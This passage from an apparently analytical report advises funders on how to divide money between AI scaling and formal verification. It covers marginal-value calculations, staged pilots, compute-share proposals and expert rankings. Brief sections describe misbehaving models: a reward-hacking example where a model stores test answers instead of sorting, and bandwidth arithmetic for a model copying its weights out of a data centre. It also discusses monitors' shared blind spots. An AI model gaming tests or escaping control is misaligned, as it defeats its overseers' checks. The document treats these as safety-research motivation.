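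But a private company soon produced something closer to what they wanted. Axiom's *The Stacks Project, formalized in Lean* presents a library of about 16 million lines that covers a standard 7,500-page reference work on algebraic geometry. Anyone can import its definitions and theorems into a new proof. If mathematicians adopt it, funders will have less reason to pay for large libraries of this kind. Funders may still need to pay people to check the definitions and maintain the code, because this work brings a start-up much less attention than a launch does.

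Proof checkers also need maintenance. In 2026 Lean's developers dealt with a soundness bug, a fault that can let a checker accept a false statement. Large proofs can also be hard to check. When Buzzard tried to compile the Fermat proof, the computer ran out of memory, and Anthropic had to lend a machine with 96 processor cores and 500 gigabytes of memory. A proof is less useful as public evidence if only a few well-equipped organisations can check it. Faster checking software or a public computer that rechecks important proofs would help, and neither requires a more capable model.

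Adoption may be the slowest part. ARIA says a proof's value depends on "the set of parties willing to act on it". For example, a regulator has to be confident that a proof applies to the software a company sells and not an earlier version. ARIA is still working out who will maintain its tools after the programme ends in December 2027.

Before paying for any of these things, a funder can test the best general model on the task and repeat the test when the next one comes out. If the first model produces 20% of the definitions an expert would accept and its successor produces 60%, a three-year grant to automate the task looks like a poor idea. If both fail because nobody has recorded how the warehouse works, waiting for a third model probably won't help.

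### When a proof checker helps train the next model

Money for verification can also speed up scaling. During training, developers reward a model when its work passes an automatic test, and models sometimes learn to pass the test without doing the work, which is called reward hacking. Suppose a model has to write a program that sorts lists, and the grader tries the program on five lists. The model could write a program that only stores the five correct answers. A proof checker would reject that program, because the model would have to prove that, for every possible list, the output is in order and contains the same items as the input.

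The reward is still only as good as the specification, and a model may well learn to exploit a weak one during training. But a checker rules out many ways of cheating that a handful of tests would miss.

Dalrymple sees this as a "win-win". Frontier developers want hard new tasks for training, and ARIA will give them its tools as open source, along with examples such as a verified firewall. Models that learn from these should get better at proving things, which would make the tools more useful to everyone else. Anthropic's work provides some support for the idea, as Claude seems to use partial Lean proofs to check its hypotheses while looking for new results.

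The same observation can worry a funder who thinks AI is already advancing too fast to control. If formal proof helps a model discover new mathematics, it may also help with AI research, so a grant meant to make AI safer could also speed up the development of more dangerous systems. In 2025, ARIA addressed a related risk by requiring the winner of the £18 million grant to work in a secure environment and guard against leaks of model weights and important algorithmic ideas. ARIA's open tools are probably less sensitive, but once it has released them, it can't choose who trains models on them.

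The size of this effect is uncertain. The £18 million would pay for less than three hours of the five largest developers' estimated research computing, but a good training signal could be worth far more than it cost. If ARIA's tools made all of that research 0.1% more productive, the gain would be worth about $80 million a year to the developers, and a year of progress would arrive about nine hours sooner. Whether that is a serious drawback depends on how much safer the same tools make the software people rely on.

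Additionality applies to harms as well as benefits. If the labs would soon have built equally good checkers themselves, ARIA's tools hardly speed up their progress, but their models' proofs would also have improved without ARIA. A funder that treats the faster progress as inevitable therefore can't claim credit for the better proofs.

The choice of project can reduce the conflict. Proofs about code and mathematics make excellent training material, so the labs are likely to pay for many of them. A model of one country's medicine supply chain, or a regulator's procedure for accepting proofs, would do much less to improve the next frontier model, so the labs have less reason to pay for it.

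## Setting the split and deciding when to change it

A funder who knows what verification might add still has to compare it with everything else the same money could do, and most of the numbers in that comparison are guesses. A procedure is useful mainly because it shows which guess the decision depends on:

1. Name the outcome. "Safer AI" is too vague for comparing projects. "Fewer patient records stolen from hospitals" and "an AI that can run a biology laboratory without endangering the public" are both definite, and they lead to very different grants.
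2. Estimate the marginal value, meaning what the next dollar would buy, not what the average dollar has bought so far.
3. Discount that value for the chance of failure and for whatever would arrive without the money.
4. Check how much the field can absorb, in people as well as dollars.
5. Stage the money, so that a cheap early result decides whether the expensive part goes ahead.

### Estimating the value of the next dollar

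Research tends to have diminishing returns because funders pick the most promising projects first. A simple way to represent this is to assume that every doubling of a field's spending adds the same value, so going from $1 billion to $2 billion helps as much as going from $2 billion to $4 billion. The field's total value is then k × ln S, where S is its existing spending and k is its importance. The value of the next dollar is the slope of that curve, k/S.

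A funder can estimate the importance k by asking experts what doubling a field's spending would be worth. Doubling adds benefits of 0.69k, because the natural logarithm of 2 is about 0.69. If experts think that doubling the money for verification would bring benefits worth $690 million, k is about $1 billion.

Suppose that scaling research gets $100 billion a year, verification gets $1 billion, and both have the same k. (All the inputs here are invented.) The next dollar is then worth 100 times more in verification, but that figure shrinks quickly:

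| Assumption added | Value of a verification dollar, compared with a scaling dollar |
|---|---|
| None | 100 |
| The work has a 10% chance of success | 10 |
| 70% of the benefit would arrive anyway | 3 |
| 95% would arrive anyway, instead of 70% | 0.5 |

The funder should choose verification at 70% and scaling at 95%, with the switch at 90%. Few people could say with confidence whether the true figure is 85% or 95%, so a funder whose estimate is this close to 90% would benefit from spending some money to find out, for instance by testing the newest general models on the task.

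The 70% should also be the probability that others would have done the project too, given that it works. This is usually higher than the chance that others solve a typical problem in the field, because the easy problems that a grantee is most likely to solve are also the ones that others are most likely to solve.

### How far to trust the formula

The table discounts verification but not scaling, which biases the comparison against verification. A foundation that gave $10 million to a large AI developer would mostly pay for experiments the developer was going to run anyway. If 90% of the benefit would have arrived without the gift, a scaling dollar is worth a tenth as much, and the 0.5 in the last row becomes 5. This is the realistic case for a small outside funder, so it should usually compare verification with other safety research rather than with scaling.

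The assumption about doublings matters just as much. If value grew with the square root of spending instead, the next dollar in a field with 100 times less money would be worth only 10 times more. After discounting for the 10% chance of success and the 70% that would arrive anyway, a dollar spent on verification would be worth 0.3 dollars spent on scaling, instead of 3. Nobody has measured which curve fits verification research.

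The formula also gives absurd answers for tiny fields. A field with $1,000 of funding would look a million times better than an equally important one with $1 billion. Some fields are small because the idea is bad, in which case k should be small too. Others need a minimum sum before they produce anything useful, such as a working proof checker.

The result also depends on what S includes. Visible funding alone gives the earlier ratio of about 530, and counting a possible 1% of the large developers' research computing as formal work lowers it to about 80. With the same invented discounts (10% and 70%), that reduces the advantage of verification from 16 to 2.4. A funder should also use the S for the kind of project it is considering. Proofs about code have received most of the recent private money and proofs about neural networks almost none, so a single figure for "verification" is too low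 for code and too high for networks.

Finally, k/S gives the value per dollar only for a small grant. Giving $1 billion to a field that already has $1 billion would add 0.69k, not the full k you would get if every dollar were worth as much as the first. Even 0.69k assumes the field can hire more people. Suppose 400 specialists earn $250,000 each and a new donor adds $50 million a year for salaries. If nobody else can do the work, employers bid the average salary up to $375,000 and get the same 400 people. The money would be better spent on training new specialists, though the results would take years to appear.

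### Why small funders and whole societies get different answers

A foundation with $10 million can treat everyone else's spending as fixed. If the next dollar does three times as much good in verification as in scaling, all $10 million should go to verification. Giving half to scaling for balance would mean that half does only a third as much good. Verification keeps its advantage until total spending on it reaches $3 billion, and this foundation can't raise the total that far on its own.

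A government that controlled the whole $101 billion would have to set the total for each field. It would move money until the next dollar did equal good in both, which happens when spending is proportional to each field's discounted importance. With the inputs that gave the foundation a threefold advantage, verification's importance is 3% of scaling's, so verification should get about $2.9 billion and scaling the other $98.1 billion. The same inputs therefore imply that the foundation should give everything to verification and the government should give it less than 3%.

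The discount for what would arrive anyway is also smaller for a whole society than for a foundation. A foundation can subtract work that other funders would pay for, but a society can't, because their money is part of its total. It should subtract only what scaling would produce as a by-product. Suppose that of the 70%, 40 points would be a by-product and 30 would come from other funders. The society's discount is then 40%, and verification's share rises to about $5.7 billion.

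A laboratory is somewhere between the two. It sets its own totals, but it can take other laboratories' spending as given and use whatever they publish.

### Paying a little to learn first

Some projects that look like bad bets become good ones if the funder can pay in stages. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that a project costs 18 units and has a 20% chance of producing a result worth 60. Committing the whole sum at the start gives an expected value of 0.2 × 60 − 18 = −6.

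Now suppose a pilot costing 1 would reveal whether the project will work. The funder always pays for the pilot, but spends the 18 only in the one case in five where the project will work. The expected value is 0.2 × (60 − 18) − 1 = 7.4. The project and its chances haven't changed, so the improvement comes entirely from being able to stop before spending the 18.

Real pilots make mistakes, and if 90% of the projects that would work pass this one, along with 30% of those that wouldn't, the expected gain falls to about 2.2. If more than about 46% of the bad projects pass, the funder loses money on average. The pilot therefore has to test whatever is most likely to make the project fail. For an AI that controls a water pump, that is probably the evidence for the ranges in the world model, and a polished demonstration of the proof software would reveal little.

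Pilots also take time, and in this field the result can lose value while they run. If the pilot takes a year and general models reduce the value of the result from 60 to 40 in that time, a perfect pilot gains 3.4 instead of 7.4. If the value drops below 23, the pilot isn't worth its cost.

ARIA set up the competition for its £18 million machine learning award in stages, which let it call off the award after spending only a small part of the money. It first paid a handful of teams to develop full proposals. Applicants for the award had to propose technical milestones and name many research directions, expecting to drop most of them. The programme also planned to narrow its application areas to between two and four in July 2026.

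### Advice for foundations, public agencies and investors

A foundation needs neither revenue nor a result before the next election, so it can fund work that no company will fund and that better general models won't produce as a by-product. Examples include proofs about neural networks, systems that engineers can analyse from the start, and the training of specialists. With $10 million, a foundation could support 20 doctoral students or young researchers for five years at $100,000 a year each. Most of their projects would fail, which is acceptable if one or two produce a method that others can build on.

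Public agencies are better placed to pay for the shared specifications and proof checkers that no firm will fund alone. They can also buy verified software for their own systems, which gives suppliers a reason to learn how to make it.

Many agencies ask applicants to find part of the money elsewhere. ARIA asked for commitments of at least £3.6 million, or 20% of its grant. Meeting a requirement of this size shows that somebody else believes in the project and might support it later. A much larger requirement would be a bad idea, because it would favour projects whose backers would probably have paid for everything. If a partner offers 80% of the money, the agency should check whether the project needs its 20%.

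An investor can use the same steps but must count only the value the company can keep. Suppose $20 million buys a tenth of a start-up that has a 5% chance of becoming worth $6 billion. The expected value of that stake is $30 million. If there is an even chance that an AI laboratory will make the start-up worthless by giving away an equivalent tool, the expected value falls to $15 million and the investor should decline, even though the free tool would benefit the public.

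The investor should therefore prefer companies with assets that a better model can't quickly replace, such as long contracts with hospitals or a collection of specifications that regulators trust. If a company's main asset is a slightly better prover, that advantage will last perhaps a year.

### Dividing a laboratory's computing power

Laboratories are often short of chips, and the current split leans heavily towards capability. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Estimated Safety Work Used 6% of AI Research Compute in July* (2026) reports the company's own 6% estimate, which covers one week. If Anthropic spends about $14 billion a year on research computing, as roughly estimated earlier, 6% of that is about $840 million. This is more than five times the visible annual funding for verification, although outsiders don't know how much of the $840 million pays for proofs.

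The percentage of computing is a poor measure of effort. IT之家's *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026) reports Anthropic's observation that safety research usually needs much less computing than training a frontier model. A team of 50 people writing specifications might use almost no chips, so a laboratory judging its split should count staff as well as computing.

Running safeguards also uses chips. OpenAI's new safety monitoring adds about 20% to computing needs, according to Constantin (2026), *OpenAI’s safety monitoring adds about 20% compute overhead*. A job that needed 100 chips would need 120, and monitoring would use a sixth of the total.

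Some proofs could give protection that doesn't depend on a monitor detecting anything. *AI Security Priorities* suggests a verified network that can't send out more than a set amount of data. A model with a trillion weights of one byte each takes up 1,000 gigabytes, so with a limit of one gigabyte a day, it would need almost three years to copy itself out through that network. The agenda adds that limiting data this way is easier inside an AI company than in an ordinary data centre, because the operator is allowed to inspect the traffic.

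*Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (Gan, 2026) presents a mathematical model of how an imaginary laboratory divides all its computing power. The laboratory starts with 50% on capability research, 5% on safety research and 45% on customers. Over 18 months, its AI advances from automating programming to beating top experts at their own work. Safety research builds up knowledge that lowers the risk of losing control of AI in every later month.

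In Gan's main scenario, research speed grows with the square root of computing power. Moving five percentage points from capability to safety would therefore double the safety share but slow capability research by only about 5%. The laboratory would finish the 18 months of research about 18 days late.

Taking the extra computing from customers would cause no delay, but they would get less service. Gan finds that if customers gave up about two months' worth of service, and the laboratory did more of the extra safety work early on, the chance of catastrophe would fall from 75% to 51%. If the chance started at 25%, it would fall to 14%. These numbers depend on assumptions about how dangerous AI is and how well safety research works, and Gan presents them as a scenario, not an estimate. They can't show how much of the safety budget should go to proofs.

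The model is more useful for deciding who should give up chips. If research chips can switch to serving customers as soon as the research is done, any delay harms customers, and in the main scenario the chips for extra safety work should come from those serving customers. If research chips can't switch, capability research should contribute. One large developer's 2026 accounts show that at least 73% of its computing spending went to uses other than serving paying customers. Gan calculates that, at that share, taking chips from capability research causes a smaller loss whether or not they can switch.

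Gan argues for spending early because knowledge gained sooner protects more of what follows. This is compatible with waiting for better models to make proofs cheaper, because the two apply to different parts of the work. A laboratory can start now on specifications, world models and training people, which waiting won't make much cheaper. It can put off large proofs that next year's model may write for a tenth of the price.

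### Proposals for a fixed share

Several people have suggested rules that would set the split in advance. The best known proposal is *Managing extreme AI risks amid rapid progress* (Bengio, Hinton and colleagues, 2023). *We need commitments for 25% compute for safety by 205 ECI points* (ptd, 2026), a forum post, proposes raising safety's share of compute when models reach a given score on Epoch AI's index of capabilities. *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Dean and Larsen, 2026) proposes limiting capability research instead of setting a minimum for safety.

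| Share | Of what | For what | Status | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | Computing power that OpenAI had secured by 2023, over four years | Aligning superintelligent AI | Pledge | Gan |
| At least one third | AI research and development budgets | Safety and ethical use | Proposal | VentureBeat |
| 25% | Computing power | Safety, once models score 205 | Proposal | ptd |
| 20%, down from 66% | Computing power | Capability research | Example of a slowdown | Dean and Larsen |
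| About 6% | Anthropic's research computing | Safety | Estimate for one week in July 2026 | EconoTimes |

The figures aren't comparable, because each is a share of something different. OpenAI pledged a share of a fixed stock of computing power. If a company's computing power doubles every year, 20% of the original amount is 1.25% of the total after four years.

The proposal for a third is also loosely worded. VentureBeat gives the 2023 wording as "safety and ethical use", while Scimex's *How do we manage the 'extreme risks' posed by advanced AIs?* describes money for assessing and mitigating risks. Either could include content filters, audits and studies of bias as well as proofs. A third of $80 billion is about $27 billion. Spending just 1% of that on verification would exceed all the visible funding for it today, but the proposal doesn't require even that much.

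ptd suggests a rule that takes effect at a level of capability, which has the advantage of not requiring a forecast of dates. The 25% figure has a weaker basis. It is the midpoint of the range that nuclear plants often spend on safety as a share of capital costs, and ptd admits that the calculation linking index points to danger is heavily simplified.

Gan finds that a laboratory loses little by committing to a constant share before it knows how well safety research works, unless that research also speeds up capability. Proof checkers may well speed it up, because developers use them to train models. A constant share is therefore easier to defend for safety research in general than for verification. A laboratory that funds verification should keep measuring whether the work is also making its models more capable.

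Outsiders would have to check any such promise, and somebody has to decide which work counts as safety. Dean and Larsen propose that companies log the chips, user and purpose of every computing job. They argue that the basic version would be too easy to cheat, but that extra measures could limit the error to about 6%. If that means six percentage points, the limit is as large as Anthropic's entire safety share. In *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, Anthropic promises to give independent evaluators access to its systems and data. That would help, and a funder could ask the evaluators to report formal verification separately.

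### Would other safety work do more good?

Comparing verification only with scaling makes the decision too easy. Suppose other safety research, such as testing and monitoring, gets $2 billion a year, has the same k, and succeeds half the time, and half of its benefit would arrive anyway. A dollar for this work would then be worth 12.5, compared with 3 for verification and 1 for scaling. Verification scores lower, even though it gets half as much money, because the invented numbers make it far less likely to succeed and more likely to arrive without help. A funder who thinks gatekeepers have a 60% chance of working in some application would favor verification instead.

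In a comment on *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI*, Hatfield-Dodds, who bet against the unpickable lock, sharpens this objection by arguing that supporters talk about closed, well-understood systems when they claim guarantees are feasible, and about powerful general AI when they claim guarantees are important. Different people often make the two arguments, but a funder who combines them will badly overestimate the benefit.

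Each application should have its own line in the budget, with its own chance of success and its own benefit, so that one project's chance isn't combined with another's benefit. Suppose a verified firewall has a 60% chance of success and would be worth 10, while a proof that makes a general research AI safe has a 2% chance and would be worth 1,000. Their expected values are 6 and 20. Multiplying the firewall's 60% by the proof's 1,000 would give 600, which is not the expected value of either project.

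Ammann replies that narrow applications matter more than critics think. Securing power grids, water supplies and software would limit what a criminal or a rogue AI could destroy. Developers can also reuse a world model and specification when a new AI replaces the old one, which spreads their cost. Hatfield-Dodds agrees that better software security would be great but doesn't regard it as an AI safety agenda. Another commenter does, because thieves who copied a powerful model could undo its developer's precautions. For a funder, the label matters less than whether the chosen outcome includes such thefts.

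Ammann also argues for an "anytime" portfolio, in which researchers develop several safety methods so that the best available one is ready whenever dangerous AI arrives. Testing can help this year, gatekeepers perhaps in five years, and rewritten networks much later, if at all. The *Singapore Consensus* similarly treats guaranteed safety by design as one line of research among many in a layered defence.

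Layers of safeguards help most when they fail for different reasons. Two safeguards that each miss 10% of dangerous actions will together miss 1% if their failures are independent, but still 10% if they miss the same actions. *AI Security Priorities* warns that AI agents trained on similar data are likely to share blind spots, so having one agent review another gives weaker protection than two human reviewers would. It recommends formal verification as one of the more independent checks. A proof can fail because the world model is wrong, but not because the proof checker shares the agent's blind spots.

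The portfolio argument, however, applies to the field as a whole. A foundation with $10 million doesn't need to fund every method. It should find out what the rest of the field is funding and fund what is missing.

### What ninth place means

*AI Security Priorities* is the nearest thing to a published ranking that a funder could use. Fourteen experts at a workshop scored the importance of possible projects, seven others scored the effort each would take, and researchers counted existing efforts. The agenda then calculated cost-effectiveness as

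importance / (effort × (existing efforts + 1)).

This closely resembles k/S, but uses the number of existing efforts instead of their spending. The "+1" is the new project, which gets an equal share of the credit.

| | Formal verification of security properties | Hub of security guidance and tools |
|---|---|---|
| Importance | 35.2 | 8.75 |
| Place by importance | 9th | Outside the top ten |
| Cost-effectiveness | 0.03 | 2.29 |
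| Place by cost-effectiveness | Outside the top ten | 1st |

The experts thus rated formal verification about four times as important as the hub, but its cost-effectiveness score was about 76 times lower because of effort and existing work. Dividing importance by cost-effectiveness gives a combined figure for these two factors, which is roughly 300 times higher for formal verification. If AI agents cut the effort tenfold, its cost-effectiveness score would rise to about 0.3, still below the 0.48 of the last item in the cost-effectiveness list.

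A funder with a large budget can't just follow that list, though. The world needs one good hub, perhaps two, and by the agenda's formula, building the first halves the value of building a second. Formal verification could use far more money before running out of useful projects, so it makes more sense for a funder that has already paid for the cheap items.

Formal verification's ninth-place ranking is also sensitive to a single expert's score. The agenda converted the experts' five-point scores so that a 4 counts as 10 and a 5 as 100. If one of the 14 experts had changed a 4 to a 5, formal verification would have gained at least six points and moved to fifth place. The opposite change would have pushed it out of the top ten. The agenda discloses that one co-author helped found a company whose products are close to the recommendation, and RAND had independent reviewers check for bias.

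The experts were also scoring a narrow item, provable ways to stop an AI from taking specific actions such as copying itself out of a data centre. Research on using AI to write more secure code was a separate item, which came fifth for importance and had four times the cost-effectiveness. We can infer little from the ranking about verified software for hospitals, and nothing about verified mathematics.

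### Milestones that should move money

A funder can avoid many later arguments by writing down, before the first payment, what results would change the split. The thresholds below are examples, and a real funder would set them with people who know the project.

| Work | Milestone | If the project reaches it | If it doesn't |
|---|---|---|---|
| Proofs about code | A general model proves 80% of a fixed set of properties without help | Move money from proof search to specifications | Fund specialised tools for another year |
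| Gatekeepers | A pilot runs for a year without a breach and blocks under 5% of harmless proposals | Pay for a second site with different equipment | Find out which part of the world model failed before paying more |
| Proofs about neural networks | Tools handle a network ten times larger at the same cost within two years | Try another tenfold increase | Keep small grants for new methods and stop buying computing power |
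| Open tools | Three organisations use them in real products without grant money | Switch to paying for maintenance | Ask the intended users what is missing |

The set of properties in the first row has to stay secret, or developers may train their models on it.

A milestone for a gatekeeper needs to measure both security and usefulness, because a system that blocks everything will never have a breach. *AI Security Priorities* warns that if verification is so restrictive that it prevents productive use, companies will bypass it and deploy AI agents anyway.

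### Signs that a grant is going wrong

An empty specification is the most dangerous failure because the proof is valid and the report is accurate, so neither shows the funder that anything is wrong. A funder can test for it by hiring someone to make 20 versions of the program, each with a deliberate fault that would matter to a user. If the team can still prove five of them correct, the specification is too weak, and the grant should pay for fixing it before funding another proof.

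Sellers may also describe a system as "verified" when it has only been tested. A contract can prevent this by requiring the exact property proved, the assumptions, the proof, and instructions an outsider can use to check it. A supplier who can provide only a test report may still have a good product, but the funder should pay only the price of testing.

Tools that nobody adopts are harder to spot early, because downloads and conference talks can make a project look busy. A better measure is how many people use the tool without the grant paying them to. Hatfield-Dodds told supporters of guaranteed safe AI, "I would love to see a demonstration project", and a funder can reasonably ask for the same. One working pump with a gatekeeper would be better evidence than ten more papers about the design. Another commenter pointed out, less than a year after the framework paper appeared, that it would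 be unfair to demand this in the first few months, but the lack of a demonstration becomes harder to excuse every year.

Grants can also duplicate work inside AI laboratories, which often don't announce a project until they have finished it. Before each large payment, the funder could ask the main developers, in confidence if necessary, whether they expect to release something similar within a year. They may refuse to answer or change their plans. If one of them releases a better tool, the contract should let the grantee drop its own and spend the rest of the money on the parts that the new tool lacks.

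The split need not change with every new model. A doctoral student needs about five years of support, and a research group that loses half its budget may not recover even if the funder later restores the money. A sensible compromise is to promise salaries for several years but release money for computing and large proofs a few months at a time. The funder can then quickly adjust the parts of the budget that AI progress changes fastest, while keeping the researchers in place.
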